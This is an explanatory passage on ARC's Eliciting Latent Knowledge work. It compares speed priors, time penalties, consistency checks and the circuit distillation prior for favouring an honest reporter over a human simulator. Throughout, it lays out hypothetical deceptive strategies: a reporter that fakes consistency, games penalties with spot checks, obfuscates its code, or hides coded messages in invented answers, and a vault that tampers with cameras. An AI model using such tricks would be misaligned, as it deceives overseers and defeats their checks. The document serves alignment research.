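### Reusing the predictor's work

The human simulator has to do inference in the whole human net to report whether the diamond is in the vault. Christiano and colleagues say this seems like much more work than looking the answer up, which is all the direct translator has to do. Training a separate reporter for each question should widen the gap, because the simulator needs the whole net even for one simple question.

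ARC's sample code times the reporter with a clock. In practice, a developer would calculate the time from the network's design and the input, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. The parameters must also affect the time, but an ordinary network takes the same number of steps whatever its parameters are, so the reporter needs a design that lets it stop early.

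A developer could instead cap the reporter's time, but a cap based on ARC's limit on computation would be too loose to help. Suppose the predictor takes 10¹⁵ steps to make a forecast, the translator takes 0.1% as many, or 10¹², and the simulator takes 10⁹. Both reporters fit within a cap of 1% of the predictor's time, and a penalty on time would select the simulator because it is faster.

Those numbers assume that the translator slows down as the predictor grows, as it does in ARC's Game of Life example. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, where answering almost any question might require looking at many nodes. This is slow even if the work on each node is trivial. If the simulator always took the same time, it would eventually become faster than the translator, just as it eventually became shorter.

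The simulator does best-effort inference, so it spends longer on harder questions, and it has to do all of that computation itself. The translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done to make the forecast. Larger predictors do more inference, so the translator's speed advantage might keep growing.

A reader of ARC's report asked why reuse wouldn't also shorten the translator. Christiano replied that it does, but that it saves at most the length of the human's model, which doesn't depend on the predictor's size. The saving in time can be as large as the computation needed for inference in the human's model, which grows as computers become more powerful.

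### Speed priors

Researchers often discuss such penalties in terms of a speed prior, a probability distribution that gives little weight to anything that takes long to compute. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that gives a string of symbols x the weight

S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

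The sum runs over all programs p that output x, where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to produce x. Adding one bit to a program's length or doubling its running time halves its weight. The weight equals 2^−(|p| + log₂ t), which contains the same sum of length and log time that Demski used to define L-knowledge. Schmidhuber's original is the same up to a constant factor, except that it counts length twice.

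Filan and colleagues prove two properties that justify the name "speed prior". Strings that no program can produce within t steps have a combined weight of at most 1/t. Programs whose running time grows faster than that of another program for the same sequence contribute a share of the sequence's weight that approaches zero as the sequence gets longer.

This prior would still do little to favor the translator. In an earlier example, the translator was 9 billion units longer than the simulator. If a unit is one bit, the translator would have to be 2^(9 billion) times faster to get the same weight. Unlike ARC's penalty, which counts the time itself, the formula counts only its logarithm, so it ranks reporters this long almost entirely by length.

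Penalizing only computation time causes a different problem. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay written in response to ARC's report, argues that a strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table, which stores the training answers instead of computing them. A commenter objected that looking something up also takes time. In a circuit, the number of layers of gates needed to choose among n stored entries grows with log n, whereas checking whether a number is odd takes a fixed number of layers. The reply was that any realistic task needs more layers than a lookup does.

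A developer can detect a lookup table by asking a question outside the training set, which the table cannot answer. Subtler shortcuts would pass this test. The essay gives the example of a model trained on spheres that bounce around a box and mostly collide with their close neighbors. The shortest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions. A faster one checks only neighbors, which works until the spheres start to mix. The essay acknowledges that more varied training data would correct this, but in the SmartVault the missing data are the cases that people cannot label.

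Filan and colleagues prove that if a fast program generates a sequence, a predictor based on their prior makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. That predictor sees the correct symbol after every guess and can learn from its mistakes. Nobody corrects a reporter that wrongly says the diamond is safe, so the theorem gives less reason for optimism about reporters than it seems to.

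The usual way to discourage memorizing is to charge for length too, and this is the main reason *Musings on the Speed Prior* is skeptical of ARC's hope. Once length counts, the translator's extra length counts against it again. To win, it has to save enough time to pay for that length:

weight on time × time saved > weight on length × extra length

If the translator can be arbitrarily longer than the simulator, no fixed pair of weights guarantees that the translator is preferred. The essay reports that many additions to a simplicity penalty favor the translator, but reports finding none that work without it. By ARC's worst-case standard, none of these additions is a full solution.

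Nobody knows which weights would favor honesty. The essay suggests that the best way to avoid choosing them is to use circuit size, because the number of gates measures both how much computation a circuit does and roughly how long its description is. The essay gives no reason to think the resulting balance would or wouldn't favor the translator. The circuit distillation prior, one attempt to repair ARC's penalties, starts from circuit size.

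A speed penalty may also fail to favor speed in every part of the reporter. Some reporters might search for an algorithm while they run, for instance to interpret a small model that the predictor has just trained. According to the essay, the fastest such search takes the first algorithm that works, which is likely to be a simple one and not the fastest. The penalty would then select a fast search that tends to find simple reporters, and the simulator would again have the advantage of being shorter.

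The essay tentatively concludes that favoring speed more strongly probably makes AI safer but may make it less competitive, in which case it is unclear whether this is a good use of the alignment tax. Part of its evidence is that neural networks often generalize worst when they are only just large enough to fit their training data, and a strong preference for small networks would favor networks of that size. This matters less for ELK than for AI in general, because ARC penalizes only the reporter, so any harm to generalization would affect the reporter's answers and not the predictor's forecasts.

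### When the training questions are too easy

The translator's speed advantage depends on how much computation the simulator needs during training. In ARC's counterexample to the plain time penalty, the human's net can answer every training question exactly and quickly, so the simulator's time stops growing, and a large enough predictor makes the translator slower than the simulator.

Exact inference is sometimes infeasible, as with the encrypted message mentioned earlier. But Christiano and colleagues point out that such a message could defeat both reporters. If a thief's radio sends one that the predictor cannot read, the translator has no text to look up. The simulator cannot read it either, so the penalty does not favor either reporter.

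A useful training question must be hard to answer in the human's net but have an answer that the predictor has already computed. For example, a predictor might use faint vibrations to work out where a robot is moving behind a wall, because this improves its forecasts. The robot's trusted operator could supply the correct label. The translator would read the robot's position from the predictor, while the simulator would have to infer it again from the vibrations.

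One can estimate how many such questions a training set needs. Suppose the translator always takes 10¹² steps, while the simulator takes 10⁹ on an easy question and 10¹⁴ on a hard one. If a share p of the questions are hard, the simulator's average time is

(1 − p) × 10⁹ + p × 10¹⁴

This equals 10¹² when p is about 1%, so the translator is faster on average if more than about 1% of questions are hard. But it then has to compete with a hybrid that simulates the human on easy questions and translates on hard ones. The table ignores the time the hybrid needs to tell easy questions from hard ones.

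| Share of hard questions | Human simulator | Direct translator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁹ | 10¹² | 10⁹ |
| 0.1% | 10¹¹ | 10¹² | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 1% | 10¹² | 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10% | 10¹³ | 10¹² | 10¹¹ |

The hybrid is dangerous because a perfect deception makes the question look easy. If a screen in front of the camera shows a flawless image of the diamond, a viewer would see no reason for doubt, so the hybrid would simulate the viewer and answer that the diamond is there.

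So besides containing hard questions, a training set must make translating a cost-effective way to save time, with no other change to the simulator that would save more, Christiano and colleagues write. They do not know how to build such a set, but they cannot rule one out, and they say this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones, including the one to the simplicity penalty. *Musings on the Speed Prior* calls the same argument very fragile because it depends both on how hard inference is and on how complex the training data are.

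### Does a better-informed simulator have to grow?

AI assistants might supply the hard questions. A commenter on ARC's report pointed out that a developer who spends more on the predictor can also spend more on the assistants, so a simulator of the people those assistants teach should grow too. The commenter asked why ARC treated the simulator as growing in its discussion of time but not in its discussion of length.

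Christiano agreed that something similar applies to both, but thought it more plausible that developers could keep making the inference harder than keep making the simulator longer. He was less sure about length because, as already mentioned, there might be a limit to what people can learn by doing science, and the assistants would share parameters with the predictor. He did not consider these differences in kind and had no strong views on the matter.

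He also noted that training needs relatively few high-quality labels, so developers can use a great deal of computation on each one. At the earlier figure of $1,000 per label, if one run of the predictor costs a cent, the assistants could use as much computation as 100,000 runs on one label. A simulator that repeated all this work would be 100 million times slower than a translator that takes 0.1% as long as the predictor.

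The simulator will often have a quicker way to get the same labels than repeating the work. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano suspects that even very elaborate ways of gathering evidence would leave the simulator a simple shortcut. It could treat itself as a model of the assistants and predict the outcome of their interaction without following each step.

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest proposed training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would generalize to telling the truth. ARC replied that the reporter might instead learn to simulate an evaluator only somewhat better than any in the training data. If that simulation is simpler and faster than translating the model's knowledge, training won't push the reporter further, and the evaluator may still miss some kinds of tampering. ARC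 accepted that a simulator of AI-assisted people might be too slow or too complex, or even right about everything. To rely on it being too slow or complex, someone would need a new argument that its computation is unavoidable and that skipping it produces wrong answers in training.

### Charging for the predictor's computation

A plain time penalty charges the reporter only for its own steps. The human simulator gets the forecast video free, although the video is the last thing the predictor computes. The translator needs only facts about the diamond, which the predictor has to work out on the way to the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest charging the reporter for everything the predictor had to compute to produce the values it reads:

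penalty = reporter's own steps + predictor's steps needed for the values it reads

Both terms are necessary. Without the first, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the whole forecast without penalty. ARC's sample code gets the same effect by giving the reporter only the inputs and the random numbers that the predictor uses, and then timing it. To use a later value, the reporter has to compute everything that leads up to it.

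Suppose the video lasts ten minutes and the predictor simulates events in order, taking 10¹⁴ steps for each minute. A thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond in minute two. In minute nine the screen rips, so people watching the video can label the theft correctly. The translator can answer after 2 × 10¹⁴ steps, when the predictor has simulated the theft. The human simulator's answer depends on whether a viewer will ever see a clue, so it needs the whole video, which takes 10¹⁵ steps. The penalty therefore favors the translator here, as intended.

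A reporter doesn't always need the whole video to know what people will believe. When each further value takes a lot of computation, a reporter can save time by reading the predictor's values in order and stopping once it finds a good argument for an answer. It might use a coarse, fast model of events whose predictions are sometimes confident enough to decide. An honest reporter would answer "the diamond is there" only after finding an argument that the diamond really will be there. A reporter that also stops when it finds an argument that people will believe the diamond is there can finish sooner.

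Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a careful robber who tampers with the camera before doing anything else. From then on, the camera will show an undisturbed diamond whatever happens, and no viewer will ever find a clue. The robber will take the diamond only if the theft can stay undetected. Suppose the robber tampers with the camera in minute one and decides in minute eight whether to take the diamond.

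| | Direct translator | Reporter that stops early |
|---|---|---|
| What it waits for | Whether the diamond leaves the vault | Whether the diamond stays, or people will believe that it does |
| When it can answer | Minute eight | Minute one |
| Computation by the predictor | 8 × 10¹⁴ steps | 10¹⁴ steps |
| Answer if the robber takes the diamond | "It is gone" | "It is there" |
| Answer if the robber gives up | "It is there" | "It is there" |

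The last row shows how training could select the dishonest reporter even if every label is correct. If the training set includes robbers who tamper with the camera and then give up, both reporters answer correctly, but the dishonest one stops early and uses one-eighth of the computation. It also gets the ripped-screen video right, because there it finds no argument that people will be fooled and so keeps reading.

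The vault itself could also be the robber. It searches for plans that get a reassuring answer, and if the only tampering that gets one is hiding the evidence in advance, the search will favor plans that do this.

Contest entrants proposed related penalties, such as one that increases with the number of internal values a reporter reads. The Alignment Research Center found that almost the same counterexample defeats these, because determining what people will believe may require fewer values than determining what is true.

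Forcing the reporter to read the same few values every time would prevent it from stopping early. It could also make honest answers impossible, since a predictor might store facts as a running list in an internal language, with no fixed place for facts about the diamond. Another proposal was to show each of many reporters a random selection of values, in the hope that some selections would allow translation but not simulation. This would fail if simulation needs far fewer values than translation, because nearly every selection that allows translation would also allow simulation.

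### Checking answers against one another

So far the simulator has been able to treat each video separately. Christiano and colleagues propose running the predictor on many inputs and comparing the reporter's answers. Suppose two plans and their videos are nearly identical, but a viewer can see the tampering in only one of them. If the reporter mentions tampering in that video and denies it in the other, this suggests that it is a human simulator.

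A subtler check uses correlations. Suppose robbers always take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over some set of plans, the vault stops them 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it tampers with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2% of cases.

Suppose some plans have an innocent-looking feature, X, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory and then the camera, so it gives tampering a 49% probability when X is present. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they still put tampering at 1%. For plans with X, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, while people give it a 2% chance.

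The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, while the human simulator uses only the predictor's video and explains it as a person would. The diamond looks safe in half of the cases with X. A person who sees a safe diamond considers tampering and a successful defense equally likely, so the simulator gives each about 25% overall.

| For plans with feature X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
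|---|---|---|
| The vault tampers with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| The vault stops the robber | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |
| Both, as reported | 0.5% | Less than 1% |

The simulator almost never reports both tampering and a successful defense, because either one would explain the video and a person who accepts one has no reason to infer the other. This pattern comes from human inference, not from events in the vault, so penalizing such correlations would favor the translator. To apply the penalty, a developer would ask the reporter, on many inputs, about X, tampering, the diamond's safety and its appearance, then estimate how often each of the 16 combinations of answers occurs.

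Real events would not be exactly independent. The vault might have enough resources to stop the robber or tamper with the camera, but not both, and then the translator's answers would be negatively correlated too. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's correlation would still be more negative whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. When people overestimate it, the distortion reverses, so the penalty has to reverse too.

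These checks could also make dishonest answers take much longer to compute. A reporter must answer each question without information about which other inputs the developer will use for comparison, and there are exponentially many possible inputs. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about a weak examiner who questions powerful witnesses. The witnesses cannot communicate, so they must give answers that fit a single story without knowing what the others have been asked. In general, working out such a story can take more than exponential time, so the examiner can establish far more than by questioning one witness. Honest witnesses don't have to coordinate, because true answers are already consistent.

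### How a reporter could fake consistency

Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat. Otherwise, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people usually have to choose between several consistent stories by other means, such as preferring simple explanations that have worked before. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues fits with this suspicion. Consistency checks examine only answers, so they help with ELK only through the extra computation they might force a dishonest reporter to do.

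For the correlation check, ARC sketches the following procedure for cheating:

1. Start with the human simulator's beliefs about the current input.
2. Look for a feature X of the input, and two facts Y and Z that the simulator's method is likely to correlate falsely when X is present.
3. Find out whether people overestimate or underestimate the observable effects of X, which gives the direction of the false correlation.
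4. Shift the answers about Y and Z the opposite way, without changing what they imply about the video.
5. Repeat with other features and facts until the lower penalty outweighs any loss from departing from human answers.

In the vault example, the cheating reporter would detect that X is present and that people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe when it is. It would adjust its answers to report tampering and a successful defense together more often. By overcorrecting, it might even appear more consistent than the direct translator, whose honest answers can conflict with mistaken human expectations. ARC did not know whether this would defeat all consistency checks.

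Most of this work depends only on the human's net, so it is negligible compared with running a large enough predictor. Step 3 is the exception, because the obvious way to learn how people are wrong about X is to run the predictor on several inputs that have X, which gets slower as the predictor grows.

An intermediate model would avoid this. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human net of size N, an intermediate model of size 2N and a predictor of size 10¹² × N. When the intermediate model disagrees with people about what usually follows X, people are probably wrong. If run time is proportional to model size, a million runs of the intermediate model take 2 × 10⁶ × N steps. A translator with 0.1% of the predictor's run time takes 10⁹ × N steps, 500 times as many.

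The intermediate model only has to forecast that the diamond will look safe more often than people expect. It could do this from a simple statistical pattern, without modeling how X corrupts the camera, so such a model is fairly plausible for this check. It is less plausible for a check based on effects that only the full predictor can forecast, because the cheating reporter would then have to run the predictor many times for one answer, and translating would be much faster.

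Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some check gives the translator a large advantage in computation. They would want to write out both the checks and the cheating procedure in full before deciding that cheating works.

### Extracting a translator from a dishonest reporter

Honesty may not have to be the fastest policy. Christiano and colleagues would be satisfied with showing that translating is useful enough for the fastest reporter to contain a translator, even if the reporter doesn't always use it. The hybrid in the earlier table contains a translator, which it uses for hard questions. The reporter that stops early may also translate when it cannot predict what people will believe. ARC thinks finding any question on which translating is the best strategy would solve the hardest part of the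 problem.

If developers knew which shortcuts a reporter would take, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with those shortcuts, then use the translator without them. They generally won't know, because the best shortcuts depend on the predictor, the human's model and the training data. ARC suggests using imitative generalization to find the shortcuts. People with AI assistance would take the reporter's place in training and try to minimize the total loss, including the penalty. Developers would search for information that helps them do this, which could include both a translator and the shortcuts. Afterwards, the same people would use that information to answer questions truthfully.

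Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that improved penalties would usually produce a reporter with a translator inside it. People would then need the translator and the shortcuts in a form they could use. Putting them in that form may take more computation than training a reporter that uses them, so a method whose penalty forced reporters to translate could still exceed ARC's limit on computation.

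## Attempts to repair the penalties by counting what a reporter reveals about the predictor

Penalties on length and time depend only on the reporter, so they don't measure how specific it is to the predictor. A direct translator fits one particular predictor, while a human simulator would work with almost any. Some researchers hope to repair the penalties by also rewarding this specificity.

### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

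Christiano and colleagues compare the translator to a dictionary. The translator might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. If another predictor used those nodes for something else, the test would give meaningless answers. The human simulator needs only the nodes for the video and the actions, so it keeps giving sensible answers however much the rest of the predictor changes.

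ARC therefore suggests adding the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works with to the length or time penalty. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible predictors and a reporter works with only 2²⁰⁰ of them. Someone who has the reporter needs only 200 bits to specify the predictor, instead of 1,000, so the reporter supplies the other 800. The translator and predictor together might then take fewer bits to describe than the simulator and predictor, even if the translator is longer than the simulator. The new term needs the same weight as the length penalty because both count bits.

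Nobody can count all the predictors that a reporter works with. ARC's sample code instead searches for the simplest one, and computes

penalty = length of the reporter + length of the actual predictor − length of the simplest predictor it works with

The search needs a strict test for what "works". If people checked only that the answers matched each forecast video, a trivial predictor that always forecast an uneventful day would pass. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also check the predictor's probabilities, because this one would give almost every event far too low a probability.

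### Spot checks

A human simulator can get the best possible score on the new term by memorizing what the predictor should look like. It answers as a human would if the predictor matches and outputs nonsense otherwise, so it works with exactly one predictor.

The simulator only needs to check one random part of the predictor against its memorized copy before each question. If someone altered 1% of the predictor, a simulator that made one check per question would give about ten nonsensical answers in every thousand. With a few more checks, it could easily be more sensitive to changes than the translator, which responds only to changes that affect the nodes it reads.

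These checks take almost no time, so the translator can win only if memorizing the predictor makes the simulator too long. The new term can therefore help the translator by no more than the length of the predictor's description, which can be short even for a large predictor. A predictor that models low-level physics might have 10¹³ nodes but apply the same few laws at every one. Suppose its description takes a million bits, the translator 10 billion and the simulator 1 billion. Memorizing the predictor lengthens the simulator by only 0.1%, so the simulator is still about a tenth as long as the translator.

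One objection is that the predictor can't make forecasts from physical laws alone. It also needs a description of the world's starting state, including everything it knows about human psychology, and that description can't be short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because a simulator that borrows the predictor's model of people reveals as much about that part of the predictor as the translator does. They don't consider the question completely settled, and they see the most promise in cases where the reporter is much less complex than the predictor.

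For the remaining cases, they suggest shortening the translator. If the predictor models the world in terms of quarks, a reporter could specify only that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, then search for a definition that fits both these facts and the predictor. It would not need to spell out which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. A few facts might identify diamonds uniquely, and everything else that people know about diamonds could then be used to check the definition. The simulator can't be shortened this way, because it needs all those beliefs to reproduce human answers.

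The search might still return a human simulator, because a simulator's answers also fit what people know about diamonds. To prevent this, the reporter would have to specify a family of definitions that excludes simulators. A developer could try to learn that family by training instead of designing it, but Christiano and colleagues say it is not clear that such a family exists.

### The circuit distillation prior

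In 2022, other alignment researchers proposed a different repair, the circuit distillation prior. It measures both the reporter and the predictor by circuit size, the number of gates needed when a computation is written out in full. A physics predictor with 10¹³ nodes has at least that many gates, even if its laws are short, so a simulator can't memorize it with a small circuit.

The designers of this prior also found a simpler way to cheat ARC's formula. The formula depends only on the size of the simplest predictor that a reporter works with, so a simulator only has to store the actual predictor's size and output nonsense when given a smaller predictor. Storing the number 10¹² takes about 40 bits, which is enough for the simulator to remove the translator's entire advantage.

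Their own version scores a reporter by

score = c(reporter) − log₂ P(M′ = M | the reporter works with M′)

Here c is circuit size, M is the actual predictor and M′ is a predictor drawn at random, with each extra gate halving a circuit's probability. The second term is the number of bits still needed to identify M given that the reporter works with it. A lower score is better. The prior excludes any reporter that gets a training question wrong or fails a consistency check. The designers do not expect consistency checks to achieve much alone, because a simulator can use extra gates to invent a consistent world for the questions people can't answer.

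Memorizing the predictor's size no longer helps. By the designers' count, there are about 2^c(M) circuits of that size, so picking out M still takes c(M) bits. For other reporters, they use an approximation:

score ≈ c(reporter) + c(M) − c(smallest predictor the reporter works with)

This has the same form as ARC's penalty, but with gates instead of bits. To stop the size trick from working again, the proposal is to add random gates to any smaller predictor before giving it to the reporter.

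Let T be the size of the direct translator and S the size of the human simulator. Let H be the size of the predictor's model of people and R the size of the rest of the predictor.

The translator does almost none of the work of computing answers. It has to find them already computed, stored in the same form as in the actual predictor. The smallest predictor it works with therefore seems to be the actual one, of size H + R:

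translator's score = T + (H + R) − (H + R) = T

The simulator gets the camera footage as an input and can borrow the predictor's model of people. It needs nothing else, so the smallest predictor it works with has size H:

simulator's score = S + (H + R) − H = S + R

The translator wins if T < S + R. Under a plain circuit-size penalty, it would need T < S.

Suppose the translator has 10¹⁰ gates, the simulator 10⁹ and the non-human part of the predictor 10¹². The plain penalty selects the simulator, which is a tenth the size of the translator. The repaired penalty selects the translator, which scores 10¹⁰, about a hundredth of the simulator's 1.001 × 10¹².

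Spot checks don't change this. Comparing one gate of the predictor with a memorized gate adds a gate to both the simulator and the smallest predictor that passes. These additions cancel, but the simulator still needs extra computation to compare the results and produce nonsense. The designers say that checking a hash, a short fingerprint of the predictor, fails because each bit checked has the same effect on both.

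### When the translator is smaller than the predictor

This repair seems to fit ARC's cost limit very well, because both bring the predictor into the comparison. If T is less than R, the translator is selected no matter how small the simulator is, so a translator with 1% as many gates as its predictor would apparently always be selected.

However, a translator this small may also work with a much smaller predictor than the real one. The prior's designers describe a stand-in that contains only the model of people, a human simulator and an encoder. The simulator answers the training question, and the encoder writes that answer into the places the translator reads. The translator outputs the correct answer even though the stand-in does not model the vault.

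If E is the size of the encoder, the stand-in has size H + S + E. When this is less than the size of the real predictor, the translator's score becomes

T + (H + R) − (H + S + E) = T + R − S − E

This is below the simulator's score of S + R if T < 2S + E. R cancels, so a larger predictor no longer helps the translator. The result now depends on how hard it is to write a fake state compared with reading a real one.

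| Penalty | Translator's score | Simulator's score | Winner and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain circuit size | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | Simulator, by 9 × 10⁹ |
| Repaired, no stand-in | 10¹⁰ | 1.001 × 10¹² | Translator, by 9.91 × 10¹¹ |
| Repaired, encoder of 10¹¹ gates | 9.09 × 10¹¹ | 1.001 × 10¹² | Translator, by 9.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Repaired, encoder of 10¹⁰ gates | 9.99 × 10¹¹ | 1.001 × 10¹² | Translator, by 2 × 10⁹ |
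| Repaired, encoder of 5 × 10⁹ gates | 1.004 × 10¹² | 1.001 × 10¹² | Simulator, by 3 × 10⁹ |

The designers assume that the encoder is about as large as the translator. The translator then still wins, but only by a margin of twice the simulator's size. If the encoder needs noticeably fewer gates than the translator, the simulator can win.

A developer could try to rule out the stand-in by requiring it to forecast the video as well. The designers concluded that the search would then always return the actual predictor, because training had already selected the simplest model that forecasts well. Every reporter would get the same credit, so the new term would not favor one reporter over another.

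The main derivation avoids the stand-in by assuming that the translator is larger than the predictor. But such a translator would more than double the computation needed to run the model, so ARC would reject it. It would also win only if its size, T, were more than H + R but less than S + R, so it could exceed the predictor's size by at most S − H. With a simulator of 10⁹ gates and a predictor of about 10¹², that is less than 0.1% of the predictor's size.

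A separate argument is meant to cover smaller translators. If the quality of a reporter's answers depends on how much inference goes into them, the translator benefits from all the inference the predictor has done. To give equally good answers, the simulator would need to do a similar amount of inference, so it would be about as large as the predictor and therefore larger than the translator. In the example, S would be close to 10¹² instead of 10⁹.

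This argument, like ARC's time penalty, requires training questions that are hard to answer by human reasoning. The plain circuit penalty would already select the translator if developers had such questions. Otherwise, the translator's lead depends on the size of the encoder, which nobody has estimated. The repair makes honesty easier to select, but it doesn't show that every translator within ARC's limit would be selected.

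### What remains unproved

Another gap is that a simulator might recognize the predictor with far fewer gates than the predictor contains. Let K be the size of such a check. A simulator that uses it works only with the actual predictor, so its score falls from S + R to S + K. Even without a stand-in, the simulator in the example would win if K were below 9 × 10⁹, which is less than 1% of the predictor's size. If a stand-in has raised the translator's score, the translator can add the same check, but this only returns the comparison to 10¹⁰ for the translator against 10⁹ for the simulator.

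The designers doubt that such a check exists. It would seem to need at least one gate for every gate it examines. It might avoid this by testing the results of some computations in a way that reveals which gates produced them. But if the predictor were a random circuit, a small check would not contain enough information to single it out.

A trained predictor isn't random, but the designers assume that training selected the predictor with the shortest description. A check with a shorter description would contradict this assumption, because "the smallest predictor that passes this check" would then be a shorter description of the same predictor. An efficient check would therefore need few gates but a long description, and it would have to identify the whole predictor by looking at small parts of it. Such a check is hard to construct, though the designers can't rule it out.

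The derivation also assumes that the simulator gets the camera footage without the predictor's help. This is reasonable in training, when people label videos that already exist. If the simulator had to read a forecast of the footage from the predictor, any stand-in would have to forecast well too, and might need to be nearly as large as the predictor. The simulator would then get almost as much credit as the translator.

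Another problem is how to compute the score. The designers leave implementation aside and suggest starting with distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce what a larger one does. Here, a developer would look for the smallest predictor that still gives correct answers when combined with the reporter. ARC's sample code does a similar search each time it updates the reporter. In practice, Christiano and colleagues would keep one alternative predictor and improve it alongside the real one, so the search doesn't restart with each update.

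They also warn that a reporter could lower its penalty by making the search difficult. If the search fails to find a small predictor that the reporter works with, the reporter will seem to depend on the large one. In the example without a stand-in, the simulator would win if the search removed less than 0.9% of the non-human part of the predictor. ARC suggests measuring how much the reporter helps compress each step of training, not just the finished predictor.

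Research on ordinary distillation offers limited reassurance. *Distilled Circuits* compares the language model GPT2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained to match its outputs, and does the same for pairs of larger models. It finds that the smaller model in a pair can reorganize, compress and discard components of the larger one, which suggests that distillation can find substitutes with different internals. But those smaller models only had to match outputs. A translator reads the predictor's internal states, so the relevant search would have to preserve whatever the reporter reads.

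The first term of the score, the reporter's circuit size, may be easier to handle. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, which introduces a set of talk slides, describes a result on Bayesian learning with neural networks. For certain ways of scaling the prior, and with several other caveats, such learning favors functions that small circuits can compute, even if the network has far more parameters than it needs. However, developers train with gradient descent, which may not find the same functions as a Bayesian learner. One reader gave the example of computing whether an odd number of 1,000 bits are ones. This takes only about 2,000 gates, but gradient descent is notoriously bad at learning functions of this kind. The result also doesn't apply to the second term, which is meant to repair the penalty.

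If developers could compute the score, it would also discourage the lookup tables that *Musings on the Speed Prior* expects a strong preference for speed to produce. A reporter that stores facts it could have read from the predictor depends less on the predictor and so gets less credit. The prior's designers suspect that this would make reporters generalize better.

### The obfuscated human simulator

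A simulator that makes the search difficult resembles ARC's counterexample to contest entries that tried to detect the model of people inside a simulator. In that counterexample, the simulator scrambles its own code. Entrants suggested training another model to predict human behavior from the reporter, measuring how little the reporter must change before it predicts people well, or looking for structures it shares with a known model of people. They could test the predictions on questions that people are unsure about, which the training set leaves out.

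The Alignment Research Center calls the scrambled reporter an obfuscated human simulator. In the extreme case, it would use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that many researchers consider possible. People could then only run the reporter and look at its answers, not adapt it to another task. Simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat the actual proposals. Unscrambling the code could take more work than training a model of people from scratch, so a test that looks for such a model would find nothing useful in the reporter.

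The same trick defeats two entries that tried to repair ARC's penalty on reporters that fit many predictors. A spot-checking simulator is an ordinary simulator with a check attached, and without the check it would work with any predictor. Both entries therefore proposed penalizing reporters that a small change would make compatible with many predictors. But if the simulator scrambles itself and its check together, no small change removes the check.

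Scrambling would not defeat the circuit distillation prior if someone could compute it exactly. The prior's score depends on which predictors the reporter works with, not on how readable the code is, so scrambling only adds gates. An approximate search is more vulnerable, because scrambled code may hide which parts of the predictor the simulator needs.

### Other ways to reward an informative reporter

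The most popular prize-winning idea also relied on the assumption that honest answers reveal a lot about the predictor. Entrants proposed giving a reporter's answers to a second AI and rewarding the reporter if the answers helped that AI with a task, usually guessing the predictor's internal activity. Limiting the second AI's computation makes the idea more plausible, because it then can't extract information from answers that encode it in a complicated way.

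A dishonest reporter can still send coded messages by varying the wording of its answers or making up answers to questions that people cannot check. If the true answer to each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions is "yes" 99% of the time, independently of the others, honest answers carry about 81 bits of information, while made-up answers can carry 1,000 bits.

Entrants proposed to restrict the reporter's wording and require consistent answers. The Alignment Research Center then had to assume that the reporter could hide its message by choosing which possible world to describe. For example, it could encode information in claims about the far side of the moon, which nothing else contradicts. A developer can avoid asking about such irrelevant facts, but when tampering is plausible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether tampering has occurred. The center considered its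 assumption about hidden messages a substantial extra one and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced it to make that assumption.

Abram Demski's entry tests whether the reporter can identify where the predictor stores facts. A person asks for the smallest change to the predictor's state that would make the reporter say the diamond is gone. The developer makes this change, reruns the later parts of the predictor's computation and questions the reporter again without mentioning the change. The person knows the correct answers even if the video looks normal, so a reporter that only interprets the video will get them wrong.

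In the center's counterexample, the reporter treats any disturbance in one part of the predictor as a coded instruction to pretend that something is different. Disturbing that part is a much smaller change than constructing a realistic theft, so the search for the smallest change selects it. The reporter then simulates a person who has been told about the theft.

Another group of entries would compress the predictor's state so that it can still answer many questions but no longer reveals what the camera will show. This may not stop the human simulator, because the compressor could run it on the footage first and store only its conclusions. Those conclusions would take less space than an honest summary, because they leave out everything in the predictor that people have no concept for. The simplest such compressor would have to list every possible world, which may take far too much computation.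 The center expects the best compressor to translate in some places and simulate in others.

A different proposal was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, and penalize only the changes between one reporter and the next. Suppose updating an honest reporter takes a million gates at each step, while replacing it with a simulator takes a billion. Then if the first reporter is honest, the later ones should stay honest.

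This fails if a predictor starts to forecast in a fundamentally new way, as when one that models gliders in the Game of Life gains a second model based on cells. The honest reporter suddenly needs a second dictionary to translate the new model. If that dictionary takes 10 billion gates, adding a human simulator for the new part takes fewer. The series then ends with a reporter that translates the information in the old model and simulates a human for the rest.

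In another entry, the predictor saves computation by passing some of its work to a helper AI that reasons with human concepts. An honest description would let the helper do useful work, while a human simulator would already have done the same reasoning. But a dishonest reporter could use the helper more effectively by describing an imaginary room where a computer is running whatever calculation the predictor needs and everything depends on the result. The helper would work out the result, even though the description had almost nothing to do with the real vault.

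### Extracting a translator from a mixture

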